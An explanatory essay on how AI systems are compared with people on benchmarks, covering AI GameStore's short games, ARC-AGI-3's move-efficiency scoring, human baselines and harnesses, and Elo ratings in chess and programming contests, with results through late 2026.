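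The rebuilt games seem faithful to the originals. After playing a rebuilt game, 25 people watched clips of the original and of an unrelated game. They rated the similarity of the mechanics at 86 out of 100 for the original and 17 for the unrelated game. This check covered only the ten public games. The researchers keep the other 90 private to limit contamination.

Three of the researchers then rated, from 0 to 5, how much each game demanded of seven abilities: visual processing, coordination in space and time, memory, planning, learning how the game's world works, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Before discussing their differences, they agreed fairly well overall (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), though agreement on individual abilities went as low as 0.56.

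These ratings show that the sample of games is narrow, with an average demand of 0.2 for memory and 0.5 for learning how the world works. Every game uses a keyboard and lasts two minutes, and few are narrative games, simulations, real-time strategy games or quizzes. The seven abilities also leave out some of what models do best, including mathematics, reading and writing, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks. Written exams have the opposite problem, since they omit much of what models do badly.

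### Two minutes of play

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 adults, with an average age of 39, through the online platform Prolific to provide the human baseline. Each person played ten games, once each, for 120 seconds, so each game had about ten or eleven players. With so few players, a different group could noticeably change a game's median. Much of this error averages out over 100 games, but less does over the ten public ones.

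Seven models played each game three times: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-32B. The harness paused the game after every second of play and gave the model a description of the game and its controls, the screenshots and actions since the last pause, and the model's own notes. The model then updated its notes and chose which keys to press in each of the next five 0.2-second steps. A full game took 120 of these exchanges.

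### Scoring against the median player

Each game has its own scoring system, so the researchers divide a model's score by the human median:

n_g = 100 × r_g / m_g, clipped to lie between 1 and 10,000

Here r_g is the model's raw score on game g, averaged over its three runs, and m_g is the median person's score. A result of 100 means that the model matched the median player. The overall score is the geometric mean of the results on all G games:

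S = (n_1 × n_2 × … × n_G)^(1/G)

In an ordinary average, a score of 50 times the human median on one game could outweigh dozens of failures. The geometric mean rises by the same percentage whichever game's score doubles, as long as that score stays within the limits.

Suppose a model matches the median player, scoring 100, on 60 games and scores nothing on the other 40, where the floor gives it 1. Its geometric mean is 100^0.6 × 1^0.4, or about 16, while its arithmetic mean is about 60. Its median score is 100, which would make it look fully equal to people. The geometric mean also depends heavily on the floor, and would fall to about 6 if the floor were 0.1.

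An ordinary person would not necessarily score 100 either. Someone who matched the median on nine games and made no progress on the tenth would score 63.

### How models from late 2025 did

GPT-5.2 scored highest, at about 8.5% of the human median. A table in the revised paper gives 8.26%, with a 95% interval from 5.9% to 11.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.5%. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

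Few individual games had scores near that average. The models made some progress on roughly two-thirds of the games, usually reaching 10 to 30% of the median player's score, but scored less than 1% of it on the other 30 to 40%. A model that got 20 on 65 games and 1 on the remaining 35 would have a geometric mean of 7, so a score near 8 mostly reflects how many games a model failed completely. Models beat the median player on a handful of easy games where carrying out a simple strategy very quickly earns a lot of points. These wins count under the scoring rule but are weak evidence of general intelligence.

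The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as people, often 20 minutes or more for two minutes of play. Some of their mistakes were basic. In a puzzle about sorting coloured water into tubes, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. People made this mistake at first but soon stopped. In a game based on *Angry Birds*, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, ignoring gravity, or away from the target.

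Models were weakest on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world works, and they did worse when a game needed several abilities at once. The revised paper also groups 98 of the games by the ability they demand most:

| Main demand | Games | Models' geometric mean (human median = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Coordination in space and time | 38 | 8.3 |
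| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| Several abilities equally | 29 | 4.7 |
| Learning how the world works | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |

The gap between visual games and the rest is fairly convincing, but the lower rows contain too few games to rank, for example, planning against social reasoning. No game has memory as its main demand, so a model that fails a game requiring memory may be failing because of the game's other demands.

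### What the pauses change

Without pauses, the models would have failed every fast game because they answer too slowly. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, also pauses while the model thinks. Pausing helps the model by letting it spend ten seconds or more thinking about each second of play. But the model also has to commit to a full second of key presses before it sees what the first one did, while a person can correct a bad jump halfway through.

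To test whether slow reactions explained the low scores, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little coordination, mostly puzzles and turn-based games. Scores hardly changed, staying between 5.9 and 8.2, so most of the gap must have another cause.

The harness could still be part of the cause. A model saw only the most recent screenshots, so it lost anything older that it had not written in its notes, which may partly explain why models did badly on memory. In a later check, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 on the ten public games using Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9 on those games with the standard harness. The model and the harness both changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

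### Results from autumn 2026

A much larger improvement came in October 2026, when *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a harness that stores every frame of the game. The model can go back to any earlier frame, enlarge part of it and read the exact colour of a pixel. In three runs on the ten public games, it scored 120, 149 and 140, all above the human median. The best model from late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 9.0 on the same games. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with a minimal harness, so the *VISTA* harness accounts for part of the gain.

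The model could have scored 140 without beating the median player on every game. For example, five games at 1,000 and five at 20 would give 141. The public games also came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, and Han and colleagues say they cannot rule out that its training data included them. A run on the 90 private games would be a much better test.

Contamination probably doesn't explain all of the rise in scores, because scores have also risen quickly on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on games that are not fully public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a paper that Popular Science covered in spring 2026, Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues wrote that when a language model faces an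 unseen game, "the result is almost certain failure". That claim now looks out of date for short games.

On other collections of games, whether models match people depends on which people they are compared with. The human scores for *GameWorld* come from two computer science graduate students, one new to the games and one who had practised. GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA beat the newcomer, completing 63.3% of tasks and averaging 79.3% progress. It fell short of the 77.1% and 82.6% that *Game2Player* (2026) quotes for human play on *GameWorld*, which are presumably the practised student's scores. On *Game2Player*'s own, harder collection, 15 first-time players averaged 69.4% progress in real time. The strongest closed models, whose developers keep their parameters private, were not far behind in November 2026, at about 60%.

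### Whether skill at games carries over

Models' ranking on one set of games seems to predict their ranking on others. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked models on 50 computer-generated strategy games, then tested the same models on new games, including some with no betting, and the ranking stayed much the same.

Ying and colleagues compared their game-based rankings of the seven models with rankings from benchmarks that test skills outside games. Their overall ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The correlations for individual abilities ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. Physical reasoning had the highest, with a set of questions about everyday physics, and learning how a world works had the lowest, with the first ARC-AGI puzzles. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because it covers only seven models. It is also fragile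 because six of the seven had game scores too close to tell apart.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that the same models do best, not that a model at the human median in games is at the human median in anything else. Models of the same period won gold medals at olympiads while scoring less than a tenth of the median player's score on casual games. Their low game scores were clearly a poor guide to their level in mathematics, and there is no obvious reason to trust a high score more.

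Two-minute games are also a poor test of learning over a longer period. Togelius and colleagues set a different standard for general game playing. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, they would require a system to learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. Epoch AI has a test closer to this, in which models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a long board game with 21 possible objectives. Epoch marks the average and best human scores and plots each model's result against the one its general capability would predict. If skill at this game were just a by-product of general capability, every model would score close to its predicted result.

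## ARC-AGI-3: games with no instructions

In AI GameStore, a model reads a description of each game and its controls before playing. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, gives the player only a list of available actions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, so the benchmark comes closer to measuring how efficiently a newcomer learns.

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, which it calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so the game doesn't have to pause for slow models. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, but the designers checked that a million steps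 of random play did not win any later level.

The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". They rely on things nearly everyone knows, for example that objects persist and collide, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers also tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

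Twenty-five games are public, for demonstration. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. ARC Prize learned from its earlier puzzles that keeping questions secret is not enough if a developer can generate millions of similar ones and train on them. It suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours even though the prompt had not mentioned it.

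### The human study

The human baseline comes from 458 members of the public, whom ARC Prize tested in person in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, they varied in education, income, occupation and age. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game solved. The organisers did not mention AI or ARC Prize. The technical report instead gives a total of 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, most of which were not selected.

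Each person had one attempt at a game, because a second attempt would partly measure memory. ARC Prize had collected data from online players during an earlier trial, but its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* ruled out using the data for official scores because some players might have practised anonymously before logging in.

People and models got the same short prompt and list of actions, but different limits. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30, and half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Models have no time limit, but ARC Prize stops them once they use five times the human baseline number of moves on a level. ARC Prize also left out sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, which probably made the human results look a little better.

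### Scoring by moves

Action efficiency is how few moves a player needs to finish a level, compared with people. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. The score for a level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the model used. If the baseline is 10 moves and a model needs 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that needs 20 moves scores 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because a simple ratio would give half marks for taking twice as many moves, and it wanted to penalise trying everything until something works. (The formula printed in the technical report squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.)

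Later levels count more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, so the last level is worth 6/21 of the total, or 29%. A player's score for the game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Someone who finishes the first four levels at the baseline and then gets stuck scores 10/21, about 48%, and finishing those four levels faster would not help. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

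ARC Prize considers the effect of the move limit negligible, since a level finished right at the limit would earn only 4%. This seems right for the level itself. But a model stopped on the second level also loses its chance at the later ones, so the limit could lower the score more for a model that learns slowly at first and then improves.

ARC Prize changed two parts of the scoring in April. One was the baseline, which had been the second-best result among about ten players. The Decoder explained at launch that ARC Prize had excluded the best player to avoid an outlier. But on at least one level, players had to guess, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest route, so a lucky run could set a baseline that skill alone could not match. The baseline is now the median result among the people who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. If only two people finished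 a level, the baseline is still the second-best result.

The other change raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Suppose a player easily beats the baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game, then uses 10% more moves than the baseline on the sixth and scores 83% there. The player would score 95% for the game under the old cap. With the new cap, extra credit from the first five levels raises that to 100%, the maximum for a whole game. Together, the two changes raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

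### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten who tried, finished every level of each game. This is good evidence that the games are possible without instructions or training, so a model's failure can't be explained by the task being impossible. It is weak evidence of how well an individual person would do. If only one person in five could solve a particular game, there would still be about a 62% chance that at least two out of ten players would solve it.

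The results for the 25 public games are more informative about individuals. Visitors to the testing centre made 342 attempts at these games, and 145 of the attempts succeeded, about 42%. One game had 54 of the attempts; if every game counts equally, the average success rate is 45%. All ten players solved the easiest game, r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35. The success rate for all 135 games is probably lower, because the private ones are harder.

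People who do not finish a game still get credit for the levels they complete. OmniAssist, summarising a post by OpenAI, reports an estimate of 48% for the average human tester's score, based on the official logs. This is a rough figure from a company with a stake in the comparison, but it fits the success rates much better than Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

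The baseline for moves comes from an even smaller group, the people who finished the level. On the last level of bp35, that was two people out of 14. A model that matches the baseline on every level has therefore done much better than the typical tester, who often would not have got that far. The baseline may still underestimate how efficient people can be. Pay depended on solving games, not on using few moves, so players had little reason to stop and think instead of just trying a key to see what happened.

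The ARC-AGI-3 results of 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI measure different things. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people could finish, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. In *momom2's shortform*, the blogger momom2 calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get an impressive result. That accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize published its rules and the step-by-step human data for the public games. On the efficiency score, humans got roughly 50% at launch and AI got less than 1%. The choice of measure could not have created a gap that large.

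### From under 1% to almost 100%

Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50% under the revised scoring. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Alberto said that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued.

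It happened sooner. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on 24 July. By early September, ARC Prize had measured GPT-6 Astra's score on the semi-private games at 62.7% in its Standard harness and 99.9% in another harness, the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average.

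The best models tend either to misunderstand a game or to work out its rules and then play about as efficiently as people, or better. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved a game would still need far more exploration than a person. Astra's notes partly explain the efficiency. Astra reduced each game to a shorthand for where objects were and how they interacted, and used it to plan sequences of moves. The scoring rule does not count this planning as moves.

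*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate agent, which cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. On a typical cleared level it used 77% as many moves as the human baseline, yet its overall score was 59.4%. Levels have to be played in order, so the levels it didn't clear were the later ones in their games, which count most toward the score.

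*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the most recent scores, which ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the Standard harness, at 81.2%.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March–April | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
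| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Entries in ARC Prize's competition, which must run offline and be open source, have also improved. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. It had won with 12.58% in a trial competition in summer 2025, which used only three hidden games.

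### The two harnesses

A model normally reasons privately before it replies. The Standard harness discards that reasoning after each move, so on the next move the model sees only what has happened in the game and its own visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer built for its own model. It keeps the private reasoning and, when the record gets long, replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction.

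The second harness followed a complaint from OpenAI. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI said it had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the two causes OpenAI found. The model had to work out the game again after every move, and the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The starting score differs from the 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, so the 38.3% may not be directly comparable with the official results.

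François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. He rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He would allow general settings available to every customer, provided that testers reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers might make comparisons less fair.

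The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the level of reasoning effort did. ARC Prize tested six levels. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, even though the lowest of those scores came from a run with reasoning effort set to "none". Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But the article's title overstates the case. GPT-5.6 Sol also had preserved reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%, so the model must account for much of the difference.

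The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other, because every developer gets the same minimal interface, but the Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing a model with people. The testers in San Francisco could remember why they had made their last move and what they planned to do next. Using the Standard harness is more like testing someone who forgets everything after each move except what they wrote on a slip of paper. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope even with that. This may be a reasonable demand, but the people in the human study did not have to meet it.

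Some of the remaining differences favour the model. Its stored record can be longer and more exact than a person's memory, and the human testers had no scratch pad. They also could not run code, so ARC Prize treats a third test, in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers and other tools, as a measure of the model and its tools together.

When a harness is tailored to the games, its designers may have supplied part of the solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of 99% and above on the public games by July, when the best official score was about 30%. ARC Prize does not treat scores like these as evidence of progress towards AGI. It cites a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, tr87, but left it at 0% on another game, bp35.

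ARC Prize concludes from this that tailored harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, but the example supports this less than it seems to. According to ARC Prize, the researchers had designed their harnesses around three other games, so the success on tr87 came in a game the harness was not designed for. bp35 was also the public game that people solved least often. The result on tr87 does show that the model could read the grid well enough to win at least one game, although *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, mainly limits models on ARC-AGI-3.

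People cost less than Astra under either harness. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, and its best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize puts human pay at about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. If 42% of attempts succeed, as on the public games, each solved game costs about $35 including the $5 bonus, roughly a tenth of the per-game cost of Astra's best run. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of the energy a person's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but this comparison is less useful because a developer's price covers much more than electricity.

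### Whether the finish line moves

ARC Prize calls Astra a major step forward but does not claim it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Real problems are often open-ended, and people may disagree about what would count as solving them. ARC Prize had already urged caution about high scores at the launch, before it saw Astra's result.

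Even so, critics' complaint that the finish line keeps moving is understandable. The technical report describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", which calls for new tests as models improve. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles and 90.4% on the second, and ARC-AGI-3 was close to saturation a few weeks later. In April, ARC Prize had presented its human data as the "receipt" for its statement that AGI did not yet exist. It still holds that position, although a model has since beaten that human baseline.

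Failing a test can be evidence against AGI even if passing it would not prove AGI. Being able to add, for example, is necessary for being a mathematician but not sufficient. The changes within ARC-AGI-3 have also favoured the models, since the new scoring raised their results slightly and the second harness raised them a great deal. The complaint is stronger against the series as a whole. If every test that a model passes is then treated as only a necessary condition, ARC Prize needs to say what result would be sufficient. Otherwise, its claim that a gap remains cannot be disproved.

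The next version may also change the human standard that models are compared with. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize required that untrained members of the public be able to solve every game, but most of the people it recruited may find a test of invention much harder.

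## Elo ratings in chess and programming contests

An Elo rating is a number computed from wins and losses and used to predict the result of a match between two players. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and programming contests now use versions of it. Because a rating compares players with each other instead of counting right answers, it has no maximum, unlike the score on ARC-AGI-3, where the best models have reached the maximum.

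### From results to ratings

Suppose every player has a positive strength s, and the odds that A beats B are s_A to s_B. A player with strength 10 would then beat a player with strength 1 in ten games out of eleven. The probability that A wins is

E_A = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Strengths can vary enormously, so Elo ratings use their logarithm, R = 400 log₁₀ s. Substituting s = 10^(R/400) and dividing the top and bottom by s_A gives

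E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

E_A is known as the expected score, because a draw counts as half a win.

If two players are rated 2,000 and 1,600, the exponent is −1, so the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The 400 in the formula is a convention that makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of ten to one.

After a game, each rating changes according to how surprising the result was:

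new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

Here S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K controls how fast ratings change. With K = 20, the weaker player gains 20 × (1 − 0.09), or about 18 points, from an upset, and the favourite loses the same amount. The ratings become 1,982 and 1,618, and the favourite's expected score in a rematch falls to 0.89. If the favourite had won instead, the favourite would have gained only about 2 points and the weaker player would have lost about 2. Ten wins therefore gain the favourite about as many points as one upset loses, so the ratings stay roughly where they are if the favourite keeps winning ten games in eleven.

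### Who is in the pool

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 2,000 therefore has meaning only within the pool of players it came from. To compare a model with people, either the model has to play them or they need opponents in common. If a model scores 0.91 against an opponent who scores 0.91 against a club player, the formula puts the model 800 points above the club player, even if they have never played each other. This works only if a single number can describe a player's strength.

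Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, uses the same mathematics. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in first place there in June, with a rating of 1,510. At that rating, Fable 5 should win about 64% of votes against a chatbot rated 1,410. The rating doesn't measure how Fable 5 compares with people, because people in Arena only judge the answers.

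In programming contests, the problems can serve as common opponents for people and models. Contestants write programs to solve them, and an automatic judge runs the programs on hidden test cases. Codeforces, one of the most popular contest websites, updates its users' ratings after each round with what *FAIR* (2025) describes as an Elo-style system. It also rates the problems. A contestant rated 2,400 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2,400. A model that attempts the same problems under the same rules can therefore get a rating on the human scale without entering a live contest.

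### Codeforces ratings in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI estimated its models' ratings by simulating 12 contests from Codeforces' top division, all held after the models' training data ended. It published the results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025):

| System | Estimated rating | Percentile of Codeforces users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
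| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training and a strategy for choosing answers | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8th |

A problem counted as solved if any of ten submissions passed all the tests. Contestants get more points for answering quickly, which would favour a model that can work on every problem at once. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the problem after the same number of failed attempts. It then worked out where o3 would have finished in each contest and chose the rating that made those results most likely. By this estimate, o3 was among the 200 best active contestants, though the very best people solved more than 85% of the problems and remained well ahead.

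For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 candidate programs, and a learned scoring function ranked them to select the ten submissions. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 were correct, so ten chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. The scoring function ranked a correct one first, and o3 got full credit. Human contestants also try ideas and drop them, but they don't write a thousand complete programs during a contest.

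*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) checked such ratings with 584 problems, which olympiad medallists sorted by the skills they required. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2,719 for its o4-mini model, but Zheng and colleagues measured 2,116 at the model's high reasoning setting, with one attempt per problem and no ability to run code. At the medium setting, the rating rose from 1,793 with one attempt to 2,334 with ten. Zheng and colleagues suggest that tools account for most of the remaining gap of about 400 points between this and OpenAI's figure. A model that can run code can write a slow but reliable program to check a fast one's answers. They also estimate that assuming a model types instantly, as some technical reports do, adds another 200 to 300 points to its rating.

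Every model in their main comparison scored 0% on problems rated above 3,000, and they take this as evidence of a large gap between models and the best people. But under the Elo formula, a person rated 2,116 would solve a problem rated 3,000 only about 0.6% of the time, so the zeros add little to what the rating already implies. o3 had solved at least three problems rated above 3,000 in OpenAI's simulation, with its tools and thousand candidates.

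The medallists' sorting of the problems by topic is more informative because it tests whether one rating is enough to describe a model's ability. At the high setting, o4-mini solved 75% of problems about "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, but only 37% of those about segment trees, a more advanced data structure. Its rating was still higher on segment trees, at 2,495 against 1,923, because those problems were much harder. Its rating fell to around 1,500 on interactive problems, where a program has to send queries to the judging system to find the answer. People's ratings varied less from topic to topic, so an overall rating is a better guide to a person's abilities than to a model's.

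Converting a rating into a percentile adds more uncertainty. OpenAI puts a rating of 2,092 at the 96th percentile, while Zheng and colleagues put 2,116 in the top 1.5%. They probably counted different groups of users.

Newer models have done much better on LiveCodeBench Pro. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists GPT-5 at 2,176, Gemini 3 Pro at 2,439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,887. The best person is at about 3,800 on the same scale. Contest results from 2026 suggest that the best systems have since passed that level, at least when they can use a lot of computation.

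### Contests against the best people

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives each team of three university students five hours and one computer. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. The system got the problems in the same PDF format as the students and submitted its answers to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Willison (2025) adds that it could run code but had no internet access. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the other on its ninth submission.

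Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in a combined 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have placed it second. The total is longer than the contest because it adds up the time from the start of the contest to each solution. The next ICPC finals are not until April 2027, so newer models have not yet been tested at the finals.

In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, a model's score can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and get partial credit. Under that limit, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points in 2024, which put it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

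Two years later, an Nvidia system scored 535.4 on the 2026 problems, while the best student scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how the system worked within the 50-submission limit. In each of five rounds, the harness generates up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from each other, and uses the judge's scores to guide the next round. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version averaged 304 points with a single program per problem and 502 with the full procedure. The gold threshold that year was 438.3, so its average reached gold only with the full procedure.

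Models can look much weaker without such a procedure. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) averaged GPT-5.5's scores over nine ways of wording the prompt. The model scored below the average contestant on all but one of the IOI tasks tested. On Message, a task from 2024, it scored less than half the gold medallists' average, and so below 50 out of 100. The much older o1-ioi had produced a program that scored 79.64 on Message when it was allowed thousands of submissions.

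AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites 12 of the world's best programmers to each of its annual finals. In the heuristic final, contestants spend hours improving an approximate solution to one very difficult problem. OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour 2025 final, but Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and won. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the winning margin as about 9.5%.

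A few months later, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using about $1,300 of computation, Sakana AI reported. But the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and its overall rating would have put it only 66th among active users, according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026). A rating is a better guide than one win because it also reflects ordinary results.

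OpenAI won both AtCoder finals in 2026. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* required at least five minutes between submissions, so the system could not win by making a huge number of attempts. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

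In the algorithm final, which asks for exact solutions, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and no human solved problem C or E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system combined a small harness with a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and had no internet access. The system took about three hours to solve problem D and longer to solve E.

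| Contest | People compared | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC finals, 2025 | Teams of three students | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 12 elite programmers | Second place | First, by about 9.5% |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 12 elite programmers | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI, 2026 | School students from national teams | 535.4 of 600 | 498.27 of 600 |

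The newest models seem able to solve some of the hardest problems without a large search. In November, 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) reported an informal test on a five-day-old Codeforces problem. Only one of 519 contestants had solved it, a player rated 3,659 who submitted the answer after 109 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a solution in about 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in about 15 and a half, and both solutions matched the output of a slow, reliable program on every small case tried. The comparison of times favors the models, since the contestants had seven problems to solve in two hours. One solved problem is also far too little evidence to calculate a rating.

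These results are strong evidence that the best AI systems now beat the best people at programming contests. However, contest problems are short, precisely stated, and marked automatically. A contest rating predicts success on similar problems, but a programmer's job also includes finding out what a client wants and maintaining other people's code.

### Chess as a contrast

Chess programs have been better than people for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* links to news that the program Stockfish has passed 3,700 Elo. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The Elo formula gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.99 against a player with that rating. Stockfish is clearly stronger, but the exact figure is unreliable because chess programs get their ratings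 mainly by playing other programs.

General language models have been much weaker. They play chess against each other in Game Arena, which Google's data-science site Kaggle opened in 2025. According to the launch announcement, quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, they did "not very well". The models received the position as text and had no tools, according to Chessdom. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models.

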